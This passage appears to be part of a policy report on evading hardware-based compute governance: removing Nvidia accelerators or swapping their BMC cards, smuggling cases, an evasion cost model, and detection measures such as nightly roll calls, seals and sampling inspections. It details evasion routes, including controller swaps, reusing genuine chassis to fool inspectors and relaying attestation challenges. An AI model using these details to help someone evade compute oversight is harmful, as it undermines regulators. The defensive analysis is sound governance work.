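In Nvidia's rack-scale systems, the smallest part an owner can practically remove is a board that holds both accelerators and a host processor. This makes it much harder to rebuild a small system privately than it is with separate modules. The design is less effective at protecting rules enforced through the BMC, because the owner can leave the accelerators in place and replace the BMC, which often sits on a plug-in card.

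### Taking a GB200 rack apart

The GB200 NVL72 is the design behind the DGX GB200, with 72 Blackwell accelerators in one rack. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) describes its central board, Bianca, which carries two accelerators and one Grace host processor. Each of the 18 compute trays holds two of these boards. Nvidia supplies the complete board, including host memory and voltage regulators, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The accelerators have no module connector, so an owner who wanted just one would have to unsolder the chip and build a new board for it.

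Removing a whole Bianca board is more realistic, but the board needs up to 2,700 watts at 12 volts, or 225 amps. Another board in the tray converts the rack's 48-volt supply to 12 volts. The owner would have to replace the power conversion, the cooling and the management wiring, so taking the whole tray is easier.

The tray is close to a complete server. A diagram in *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) shows storage, network cards and a BMC alongside the four accelerators and two host processors. The table lists what the rack provides and what an owner would need to run one tray elsewhere.

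| Connection | In the rack | For one tray elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A shared bus bar at about 48 volts | A direct-current supply of about 6.3 kW, or 131 amps |
| Cooling | Shared pipes remove about 85% of the heat and the tray's fans remove the rest | A pump and heat exchanger for about 5.4 kW |
| NVLink | 288 pairs of copper wires to the switch trays | Switch trays and matching cables, or no NVLink |
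| Data network | Cables to the tray's own network cards | A network switch with suitable ports |
| Management | A cable to the BMC's network port | The same cable, if the owner keeps the BMC |

A competent engineering firm could power and cool one tray. If water warms by 10°C as it passes through the tray, about 8 litres a minute will carry away 5.4 kW.

NVLink is much harder to reproduce. Each accelerator has 72 pairs of wires, or 5,184 pairs for the rack, all leading to switch chips in nine trays. The connectors take so much force to join that NVIDIA added more than 45 kg of steel to the rack, which has to withstand 6,000 pounds of force (about 2.7 tonnes).

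Because the switches are in other trays, the four accelerators in a lone tray have no NVLink connection even to each other. They have to exchange data through the host processors or the network cards. Norton puts the link between the two host processors at about 150 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s in each direction for an accelerator's NVLink connection. In the earlier example of training a 70-billion-parameter model, four accelerators would each send

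2 × 3/4 × 140 GB = 210 GB

per step. This takes about 0.23 seconds over NVLink and at least 1.4 seconds if the data has to cross between the host processors.

A lone tray would be much better at running trained models. Each accelerator has about 190 GB of memory, enough for a model with 80 billion parameters at two bytes each, and a larger model could be split by layer across the tray's four accelerators. It is unclear whether Nvidia's driver would let the accelerators work without an NVLink network, because the modules on HGX boards normally need their switches set up first.

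### The GB200 NVL4, a smaller system

Nvidia's GB200 NVL4 combines four accelerators and two Grace processors. Lenovo sells it as the SC777 V4, a water-cooled tray that weighs 36.5 kg. The accelerators connect directly to one another over NVLink, without separate switches, so this tray keeps all its fast links when an owner moves it.

Eight trays slide into a shared enclosure and plug into a midplane, a board that supplies 48-volt power and control signals. Data leaves each tray through its own network ports, not the midplane. To run a tray outside the enclosure, an owner would need to supply 5,480 watts to the processor boards, or 114 amps at 48 volts, plus power for the rest of the tray. The cooling water can be as warm as 45°C, so a simple outdoor cooler would often be enough.

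Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SC777 V4 Neptune Tray Internal Cable Routing Guide* (2025) shows how power and management signals reach the accelerators. The 48-volt supply enters a distribution board, which Lenovo calls the host board. Two metal bars carry 12-volt power from that board to the two processor boards, and a separate cable carries standby power. The HMC is a small module on the left processor board. Two cables connect it to the distribution board, and another link connects it to the right processor board.

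A sideband cable connects the tray to the enclosure's own manager, which controls power and cooling for all eight trays. Another connection allows the tray's power to be shut off quickly, and Lenovo's *Host board connectors* lists a leak sensor. Someone who moved the tray into a home-made enclosure would have to find out which of these signals the tray needs in order to start. The owner could avoid this by moving the whole enclosure, which weighs 470 kg with its eight trays and 32 accelerators.

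Rules could go in either the tray's BMC or the enclosure manager, which can remotely cut a tray's power. A rule in the BMC would move with the tray, but someone could avoid a rule in the enclosure manager by moving the tray to another enclosure.

The Grace processors are soldered to their boards, so replacing one means replacing the whole board. Lenovo's *SC777 V4 parts list* lists the board as a single part for trained technicians to install, so spare boards must exist, and a manufacturer could design a new tray around them. The BMC uses the common AST2600 chip. It appears to sit on a plug-in card, since Lenovo's *Install the host board* mentions cooling pads for a DC-SCM.

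### What later designs fix in place

Nvidia nearly reversed this integration in the next generation, GB300. In late 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia planned to sell each accelerator on an SXM module and let customers buy most of the board's other parts themselves. Lockwood, who photographed the new board at an Nvidia conference in 2025, described its processors, accelerators and network cards as individually replaceable.

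Nvidia then went back to the Bianca board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that two suppliers had trouble installing the socketed design, and that returning to Bianca ruled out replacing individual accelerators. Analysts at the bank KeyBanc thought the sockets weakened the signals, according to the technology site Wccftech.

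The host memory in Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is in sockets again. Chu, Patel and Nishball's *Vera Rubin* (2026) describes a board with two Rubin accelerators and one Vera host processor, much like Bianca, and mentions no sockets for the processors or accelerators.

| System | Accelerators | Host processors | Host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | Fixed to the board | Fixed to the board | Fixed to the board |
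| GB300, abandoned design | Socketed | Socketed, according to Lockwood | Socketed |
| GB300, as sold | Fixed to the board | Fixed to the board | Fixed to the board |
| Vera Rubin | Apparently fixed to the board | Apparently fixed to the board | Socketed |

None of the reported reasons for these changes involves security. Nvidia has already changed this manufacturing decision twice, and it could return to socketed accelerators if it solved the signal problems. Owners could then remove accelerators one at a time, so a regulator would be taking a risk by relying on the fixed design.

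Some features of Vera Rubin make its board harder to reuse. The board draws around 4,800 watts, and a single cold plate covers the accelerators, the host processor and the memory. The tray has no fans, so every part depends on liquid cooling. But the tray is also easier to assemble because its parts plug into a midplane without internal cables, which Nvidia says cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes.

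Fewer companies may build the finished trays for Vera Rubin. Many manufacturers bought Bianca boards from Nvidia and built their own trays around them. For Vera Rubin, Chu and colleagues list only three manufacturers with automated assembly: Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Smaller firms can buy trays from these three or assemble them by hand. Tom's Hardware reported a market rumor that Nvidia would supply fully assembled trays itself. Fewer suppliers would make it easier for a regulator to have a rule built into new trays and to track spare boards.

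AMD leaves more of the work on its Helios rack to other companies. It sells the accelerator board and buys some of the memory, and the firms that assemble the rack buy the rest. Public information about how Helios is built is too limited to show whether an owner could remove a single accelerator.

Nvidia still sells smaller systems. Gigabyte's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a 2026 catalogue, lists an eight-accelerator Rubin system with Intel host processors that draws about 24 kW. It also lists a desktop computer with one GB300 accelerator and one Grace processor, which runs on an ordinary 1,600-watt desktop power supply. The desktop uses a different board from the rack, but it shows that an accelerator combined with its host processor can run outside a data center.

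### Replacing the controller and leaving the accelerators

An owner who wants to escape a rule in the BMC may be able to replace the BMC instead of moving the accelerators. In servers based on Nvidia's MGX designs, the BMC is on a replaceable module, according to ServeTheHome's *Gigabyte Shows Axiado BMC for NVIDIA MGX Systems*. In 2024, Gigabyte exhibited an alternative module with a chip from Axiado, a competitor of ASPEED. The module supported the open-source OpenBMC firmware, and the chip was expected to cost only a few dollars more than ASPEED's. Gigabyte did not show the module running, so the exhibit is evidence that manufacturers make alternatives, but not that any given one will work.

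Vera Rubin continues this approach. Nvidia lets customers redesign only a few parts of its tray, including the management parts (among them a DC-SCM), the power delivery module, and the BlueField-4 network card. Large cloud companies usually have their own management modules. A replacement must fit Nvidia's connector and the space around it, but Nvidia has to give these customers enough information to make one.

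The controller in a large cloud company's servers is already the company's own product. A rule built into Nvidia's standard card would not apply to it, and the company could remove a rule from its own card by changing the firmware, unless someone else controlled the signing keys. A regulator would have to deal with each company separately, but there are only a few, and most have a lot to lose from breaking the law.

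A smaller owner has to obtain a replacement card that can start the tray and pass any checks by its other security components. The HMC stays in place, so a rule enforced there would still apply after the swap. BlueField-4 also has its own management controller, though Chu and colleagues expect most large customers to replace that card with something cheaper.

Once a working card exists, installing it takes little labor. If a technician needs half an hour per tray, including tests, a rack with 18 compute trays would take nine hours, or seven and a half minutes per accelerator. The earlier estimate for moving an eight-accelerator baseboard was two hours per accelerator, 16 times as long. For 1,000 racks, the owner would need 18,000 cards and 9,000 hours of work, or about five technicians for a year. For a small fleet, developing the card would probably cost more than installing it.

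The owner can also move a rack intact, for example to a country where nobody will inspect it. The rack still has its BMCs and their rules, but the owner then has time to deal with them. Hashrate Index, a Bitcoin-mining data site, puts the weight of a Vera Rubin rack at about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), which ordinary freight equipment can handle.

Finding a building that can run the rack is harder than moving it there. Patel and colleagues put the limit for an ordinary server rack at about 12 kW and for an air-cooled H100 rack at about 40 kW. A GB200 rack needs about 120 kW and a Vera Rubin rack 180 to 220 kW, so few existing buildings can house one without new power and cooling equipment. Nvidia also offered the GB200 as two linked racks of about 66 kW each for customers whose sites cannot support the denser rack.

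Suppliers spent months fixing leaks, overheating and faulty connections in the first GB200 racks. Even with Nvidia's help, its biggest customers struggled to install them in 2025, according to Liu, a reporter for The Information. An owner without that help would probably have struggled more. This barrier may be getting lower, since cloud executives told Liu they expected Vera Rubin racks to be much easier to install.

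### How much hardware is in each form

A retrofit has to deal with the accelerators that people already own. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A rule for Nvidia's servers would not apply to all of this hardware. Epoch AI found that Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly in TPUs, chips of its own design.

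Nobody appears to have published what share of Nvidia's accelerators comes in each form. Epoch AI's notes on chip sales indicate that most B200 accelerators are sold in GB200 systems, and Chu and colleagues write that most Blackwell accelerators are in racks. By January, the B300 generation brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Older accelerators are mostly on cards and eight-accelerator boards, and many remain in use.

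A rough estimate for late 2026 is

rack share = (a + g × b)/(1 + g)

where a is the share of Nvidia computing power that was in racks at the end of 2025, b is the share of new computing power that went into racks in 2026, and g is the amount added in 2026 as a multiple of what existed before. If a is 30%, b is 60% and the total doubled (g = 1), racks hold 45%. If a is 45%, b is 80% and the total tripled (g = 2), they hold 68%. These inputs are guesses that fit the clues above, and the range for cards in the table is a guess too.

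| Form | Rough share of Nvidia computing power, late 2026 | Accelerators per BMC | Easiest way around a BMC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack-scale systems | 45–70% | 4 | Replace the controller or its firmware |
| Eight-accelerator boards | 25–45% | 8 | Move the board to another chassis, or change the controller |
| PCIe cards | 5–15% | Usually 1 to 8 | Move the card to an ordinary computer |

Boards and cards make up a larger share of the accelerators that inspectors would have to find than of total computing power, because one Blackwell accelerator is as powerful as several older ones. But racks have more BMCs per accelerator. Covering a million accelerators would take about 250,000 BMCs in GB200 racks and 125,000 in eight-accelerator servers.

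Racks are also the easiest hardware for a regulator to reach first. Nvidia says CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius already run Vera Rubin racks. Boards and cards are older and more widely scattered, and many of their owners have no ongoing relationship with Nvidia that would give them a reason to install a retrofit.

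## What it costs to run a fleet outside its original servers

Many owners in China already run Nvidia accelerators without Nvidia's help, because US export rules bar the company from selling or servicing its best products there. These owners have to arrange their own repairs, hide their purchases and sometimes find their own chassis. An owner who moved accelerators to escape a BMC rule would have many of the same costs. Reporters and prosecutors have published enough of the prices to estimate roughly when moving a fleet would pay.

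### Repairs without the manufacturer

In mid-2025 about a dozen small Chinese firms repaired banned Nvidia accelerators, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said they worked mostly on H100s, along with A100s and other chips. One repaired up to 500 accelerators a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its test room imitated its customers' data centers and had space for 256 servers. The other firm repaired up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of each accelerator's original price.

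Chinese repairers need a working baseboard and chassis to test a loose SXM module, so they can probably get both. They can also fix much of the damage a careless move might cause. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* suggests they can probably straighten damaged pins, replace small components and resolder the GPU. They cannot repair a cracked chip, but cracks are relatively rare.

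An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without the company's support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." Nvidia has an interest in discouraging smuggling, and for H100s and A100s the claim is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of repairs workshops make each month. It may be truer of rack-scale systems, since no workshop appears to have reported repairing one.

Industry sources told the reporters that an Nvidia accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. A fleet of 16,000 would therefore need 3,200 to 8,000 repairs a year, or roughly 270 to 670 a month. The larger of the two Shenzhen firms could not handle 670 a month even if it had no other customers, so the owner of a fleet that size would probably need its own workshop.

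### What smugglers moved

Smugglers have moved accelerators in complete servers and on separate baseboards. Much of the evidence comes from criminal charges that no court has yet tested.

The clearest evidence about baseboards comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation of a ring that bought accelerators domestically. According to The Wire China, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the boards were for an American user, but a courier flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong for a buyer in Shenzhen. In January 2025 Hsu paid a deposit on 300 more boards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million. Commerce Department agents stopped the first shipment of this second order in Atlanta. Hsu has pleaded guilty, and court documents contain no indication that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

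The ring then used warehouses around New York. A Commerce Department agent, Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, lists what officials detained from one of them in May 2025:

- 91 H200 baseboards
- 20 A100 baseboards
- 23 baseboards whose altered labels hid the model
- 31 Supermicro servers with A100 baseboards
- 14 boxes of ten H200s each

Fox values the boards and servers at about $30.3 million. The numbers match the smugglers' own inventory, which uses different labels and lists 91 H200 baseboards, 43 A100 "modules", 14 "cards", 2 whole servers and 29 "motherboards". The 20 A100 boards and 23 unidentified boards add up to 43, and the 2 servers and 29 motherboards add up to 31. The "modules" were therefore probably complete baseboards, so this case is poor evidence of a trade in loose SXM modules. If every board held eight accelerators, the warehouse contained about 1,460, nearly three-quarters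 of them on separate boards.

Preparing the boards for export took little skill. In *Criminal Complaint*, a second agent, O'Neill (2025), describes hired workers who opened the boxes and covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. Export forms listed the contents as adapters. One crew relabelled 60 boards within a day. Relabelling a board is far less work than installing one in a server, but the episode shows that a ring could use a group chat to recruit people to handle such equipment in quantity.

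Some smugglers dealt in individual accelerators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida case in which defendants allegedly exported 400 A100s and received $3.89 million from China. Officials stopped two other exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 individual H200s. Prosecutors do not specify whether the individual accelerators were SXM modules or PCIe cards.

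The largest known schemes used complete servers. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner over servers worth more than $300 million. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

None of these cases appears to involve taking servers apart to ship the pieces. The Houston ring bought its boards already separate, and the other groups had little reason to remove accelerators from working servers.

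### Dummy servers

Prosecutors in New York allege that a scheme to divert servers to China depended on fake hardware. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers that it bought from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

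The manufacturer, which press reports identify as Supermicro, sent compliance staff to check that the buyer still had the servers. The defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera filmed the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and swap them.

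Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. On December 8 prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case and alleged that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had a role, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

An owner avoiding a BMC rule would have an easier time than these defendants, because after moving a baseboard the owner still has the original chassis, with its genuine serial number and a working BMC. That chassis would pass a visual check better than any copy, as long as nobody looked inside or queried the BMC to see which accelerators were present.

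### The size of the trade and the limits of the evidence

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the prices Hsu paid, they would have cost about $10 billion. The chip count is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from just over ten discovered schemes. The researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that individual shipments range from a handful of accelerators to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

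Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was his first acknowledgement of smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted its technology and said the company was investigating Megaspeed, which had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

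These smugglers had no controller-based rule to avoid. A server that crossed a border with its original BMC worked as well as before, so its new owner had no reason to replace anything. The cases show that determined buyers can acquire, hide, ship and repair accelerators in large numbers, but not what it costs to move them into unmanaged servers. The separate baseboards are the closest example of such a move, because whoever received them in China had to find chassis for them.

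### A formula for the cost

The extra cost per accelerator of moving a fleet is

E = H + L + bP + V + W + qF + D/N

The terms are:

- H: the new chassis and host, divided by the number of accelerators they serve
- L: labor
- bP: the share of accelerators broken in the move, b, times the price of one, P
- V: the value of lost performance
- W: the loss of warranty and support
- qF: the chance of detection, q, times the penalty per accelerator, F
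- D/N: the one-time design cost, D, divided by the number of accelerators, N

Avoidance pays when E is less than G, the value per accelerator of running without the rule.

There seems to be no public 2026 price for an H100 or H200 baseboard sold separately, so the estimate below uses the most recent prices from the smuggling cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* gives a price for complete servers from a failed order. The defendants allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, and 600 of these contained export-controlled chips.

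| Unit | Date | Price of one unit | Price per accelerator, at eight per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, average of the 750 | October 2023 | $227,000 | $28,000 |
| H100 baseboard | October 2024 | $180,000 | $22,500 |
| H100 or H200 baseboard | January 2025 | $185,000 | $23,200 |
| B200 server on the Chinese black market | July 2025 | Over $418,000 | Over $52,000 |

The calculation uses $23,000 for P. Subtracting the price of an H100 board from the average server price leaves $47,000 for the chassis and host. That is probably too low because 150 of the servers had no controlled chips and may have been much cheaper. If those 150 had cost nothing, the other 600 would have averaged $283,000, leaving $103,000 for the chassis and host. A middle figure of $80,000 gives $10,000 per accelerator. This estimate is rough because the prices come from different years and prosecutors do not name the chips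 in the servers.

### The other inputs

The table gives the remaining inputs for H100s and H200s. The loose modules go onto simple new boards without NVLink.

| Input | Whole baseboards | Loose modules | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chassis and host | $10,000 | $11,000 | Prices above, plus an assumed $1,000 for each module's board |
| Labor | $200 | $400 | Two hours as estimated earlier, or an assumed four, at an assumed $100 an hour |
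| Breakage | $230 | $1,150 | Assumed total loss of 1% or 5% of accelerators |
| Lost performance | $0 | $0 for answering queries, $13,200 for training | Earlier example of training over PCIe |
| Warranty and support | $2,300 | $2,300 | One assumed repair at 10% of the price |
| Design cost for the whole fleet | $8,000 | $5 million | Assumed 80 hours of testing, or an assumed new board design |
| Penalty if caught | $69,000 | $69,000 | Assumed loss of the accelerator plus a fine of twice its price |

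In the earlier training example, each step took 68% longer over PCIe, so the accelerators would do about 40% less work in the same time. An equivalent accelerator in a new unmanaged server would cost about $33,000 ($23,000 for the accelerator and $10,000 for its share of the chassis and host), so the lost work is worth about $13,200 per accelerator. Large jobs that divide the model among many accelerators would lose more.

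The warranty figure is too high for older hardware. Nvidia usually replaces a faulty accelerator for three years, so an H100 bought in early 2023 is no longer under warranty. The figure may be too low for a new accelerator, because a repair also takes the accelerator out of use and might fail.

The breakage figure is probably too high because it treats every damaged module as a total loss. If workshops could repair all of them for 10% of their price, breakage would cost $115 per module instead of $1,150.

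No law sets a penalty for avoiding a BMC rule, so the $69,000 estimate is based on export law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* notes that Hsu's company could be fined up to twice its gross gain from the offense. The estimate uses the accelerator's price in place of that gain. It leaves out prison, which executives may fear more than any fine. Hsu faced up to 10 years and other defendants up to 20.

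The chance of detection is the least certain input. Moving more accelerators involves more people, any of whom might report it. If each of k people independently has a chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the owner wants to finish in three months, or about 500 working hours, one technician can move 250 accelerators at two hours each. The estimate adds six managers and buyers for large fleets, so moving N accelerators involves k = 6 + N/250 people. That is ten people for 1,000 accelerators and 70 for 16,000. A single board of 8 accelerators needs only two people. If p is 1%, the chances of detection are about 2% for 8 accelerators, 10% for 1,000 and 50% for 16,000. For simplicity, the estimate uses the same chances for loose modules, although the extra labor would involve more people.

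### Results for three fleet sizes

The table shows the cost per accelerator. The module columns are for answering queries, and training would add $13,200 to each total.

| Cost | Boards, 8 | Boards, 1,000 | Boards, 16,000 | Modules, 8 | Modules, 1,000 | Modules, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chassis and host | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Labor, breakage and warranty | $2,730 | $2,730 | $2,730 | $3,850 | $3,850 | $3,850 |
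| Detection | $1,380 | $6,900 | $34,500 | $1,380 | $6,900 | $34,500 |
| Design | $1,000 | $8 | $1 | $625,000 | $5,000 | $313 |
| Total | $15,110 | $19,638 | $47,231 | $641,230 | $26,750 | $49,663 |

When an owner moves whole baseboards, the chassis and host are the largest cost for fleets of 8 and 1,000 accelerators. For a fleet of 16,000, the expected penalty is 73% of the total cost. Labor is never more than 2%, so making boards slower to remove would hardly change the owner's decision unless it also meant that more people had to know about the move.

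For an owner with eight loose modules, design makes up 97% of the cost, so the owner would have to wait until someone sold a finished board.

As a fleet of loose modules grows, the design cost per accelerator falls but the risk of detection rises. With these inputs, the total cost per accelerator is lowest, at roughly $26,000, for a fleet of about 1,400 modules. The exact figures depend on guesses, but the shape of the curve is more reliable. If detection depends on people talking, avoidance might cost a medium-sized business less per accelerator than it would a hobbyist or a very large company. Whole boards have almost no design cost, so their cost per accelerator rises with fleet size throughout this range.

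### When avoidance pays

The value of escaping a rule, G, depends on what the rule takes away. If the rule would permanently switch off an accelerator, the owner could replace the lost capacity by buying a new unmanaged server for about $33,000 per accelerator, so that is a reasonable value for G as long as such servers are for sale. At that value, moving 8 or 1,000 accelerators on their boards would be worth the cost, but moving 16,000 would not. Moving 1,000 loose modules would be worth it for answering queries but not for training, because moving them for training would cost $39,950 per module.

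A permanent shutdown gives owners a strong reason to move their accelerators, but a rule that only reduces performance gives them much less reason. If a power cap lowered an accelerator's output by 12%, as in the V100 test described earlier, avoiding it would be worth about $4,000 per accelerator, less than any total in the table. For 1,000 accelerators on whole boards, a rule would have to take away about 60% of their value before moving them was worth the cost. Owners may therefore comply with light restrictions even though they could physically escape them.

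The value could be higher where unmanaged servers are scarce, since an owner might then earn far more from an accelerator than it cost. It could be lower where owners can rent unrestricted accelerators elsewhere, since they would have less reason to move their own. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

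### The chance of being caught

For large fleets, the result depends almost entirely on the chance of detection. With the other inputs unchanged, moving whole boards to escape a permanent shutdown is no longer worth the cost once that chance passes about 29%. If each participant has a 1% chance of reporting the move, it reaches that level when about 35 people know. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the chance of detection with 70 people is about 7%, and the cost of moving 16,000 accelerators falls to about $17,400 each, which would make the move worthwhile.

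The smuggling cases do not show which figure is closer. The scheme targeted by Operation Gatekeeper began to fail at the New Jersey warehouse after someone tipped off the authorities, and the relabelling crew's group chat had 20 to 30 members. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips still got through (Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*). Officials seized more than $50 million worth in the operation, or roughly half of the goods.

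But officials had already found this ring. At $23,000 each, $50 million buys about 2,200 accelerators, or 0.5% of the 450,000 that smugglers may have moved over two years. Other operations also seized goods, so the true share seized is higher, but the chance of losing any particular shipment was probably much lower than half. Moving accelerators between servers in one building would also leave fewer traces than exporting them, because it requires no customs forms or foreign payments.

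The size of the fine could matter as much as the chance of detection. The estimate above uses a fixed penalty, so a very valuable job could still justify the risk. If a court instead took the accelerator and fined the owner twice the actual gain, G, avoidance would pay only when

C + qP < (1 − 2q)G

where C is every cost except the penalty. At a 50% chance of detection, the right-hand side is zero, and avoidance cannot pay however valuable the work is. At 10%, an owner moving 1,000 accelerators on whole boards would need a gain of about $18,800 per accelerator.

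Being detected adds no cost if nobody can penalize the owner. Buying, selling and repairing these accelerators is legal in China, BNN Bloomberg reports, so an owner there could move them between servers openly. The cost would then be about $12,700 per accelerator for whole boards, whether the fleet has 1,000 accelerators or 16,000. For loose modules used to answer queries, it would be about $19,900 per accelerator in a fleet of 1,000 and $15,200 in a fleet of 16,000.

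### Cheaper ways to move

An owner could reduce the largest remaining cost by reusing the governed server's processors, memory and network cards, if they fit the new server. This is possible because the rule is in the BMC. If an empty chassis with a motherboard and power supplies costs $24,000, or $3,000 per accelerator, moving a large fleet on whole boards would cost about $5,700 per accelerator without a penalty. If the warranty had already expired, it would cost about $3,400, or a tenth of the price of replacing the capacity.

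The cost of the chassis is also less of an obstacle for newer accelerators, because they are more expensive. A B200 server sells for over $418,000 on the black market, or about $52,000 per accelerator. If the chassis and host cost $10,000 per accelerator, as for the H200, moving a large fleet without a penalty would cost about $14,800 per accelerator. That is 28% of the replacement price, compared with 39% for an H200. B200 boards need more power and cooling, so their chassis probably costs more, and the real difference may be smaller.

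Replacing the plug-in controllers in a rack would often cost even less than moving the accelerators, at about $12.50 of labor per accelerator plus the cost of the new controller cards. Moving a fleet therefore makes most sense when the owner cannot replace the controller or its firmware.

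## How removal could be prevented or noticed

The risk of getting caught deters an owner with a large fleet more than the price of new chassis does, so the quickest way to discourage removal is to make missing accelerators easier to notice. Controllers, seals and inspectors can do this with the chips already in use. Stopping a removed accelerator from working takes longer, because it usually requires new firmware signed by the chip maker and, in the strongest versions, new chips.

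### A nightly roll call

The cheapest measure is a software change. A regulator could require owners to send the BMC's inventory of GPUs to a registry every night, and the registry would compare it with the accelerators that should be installed.

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it would require companies outside the US that specialize in renting out accelerators ("neoclouds") to adopt the tool.

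The main weakness of a roll call is that the owner may control the firmware that produces the list, and could change it to resend yesterday's list. To prevent this, the registry could send a new random number each night for every accelerator to sign with a key stored inside the chip. But the owner could forward the number to an accelerator in an unmanaged server and send back its signature. A valid signature therefore shows that the accelerator exists and that the owner can reach it, but not which server it is in.

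There appears to be no published trial of such a system, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a server. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centers typically have cameras already. A seal that also covers the BMC's card would reveal if an owner replaced the controller but left the accelerators in place.

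Seals cost little, but replacing them after repairs takes work. At the repair rate estimated earlier, a fleet of 16,000 accelerators needs 270 to 670 repairs a month. Each repair means opening a server, so someone would have to check and replace about 9 to 22 seals a day. The owner's staff could do this on camera, which would be cheaper than keeping an inspector on site but easier to abuse.

Skilled attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could secretly tamper with a large fraction of a data center's accelerators. An owner who wanted to move only 1% of them would have a better chance. Cameras at the exits would probably catch someone carrying out a 32 kg baseboard, but they might miss a single module, which fits in a bag.

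### How many positions to check

Inspectors don't need to open every server. Suppose a fraction f of the accelerators is missing and an inspector checks s positions at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^s

To reach a chosen chance c, the inspector needs

s = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − f)

checks, rounded up. If 1% of the accelerators are missing, a 95% chance takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, or 299 checks.

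| Share of accelerators missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a given fraction missing, the number of checks needed depends little on the size of the fleet unless the fleet is small. With 10 accelerators missing from 1,000, an inspector who never checks the same position twice needs 258 checks instead of 299. But the owner of a very large fleet can remove many accelerators while keeping the missing fraction low. If 100 were missing from 100,000, 299 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding a gap. Four such inspections a year would raise that chance to 70%.

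If the owner moves whole baseboards, accelerators go missing in groups of eight. The inspector should then check one position in each of 299 servers, because checking the other seven positions in a server reveals almost nothing new.

Far fewer checks could deter an owner. In the earlier cost estimate, moving whole boards to escape a permanent shutdown stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed about 29%. If 1% of the fleet were missing, 35 random checks would reach that level, which would be enough if finding a missing accelerator reliably led to a penalty. Even 299 checks would cost only about $15,000 before travel, assuming each took half an hour at $100 an hour. That is less than a dollar for each accelerator in a fleet of 16,000.

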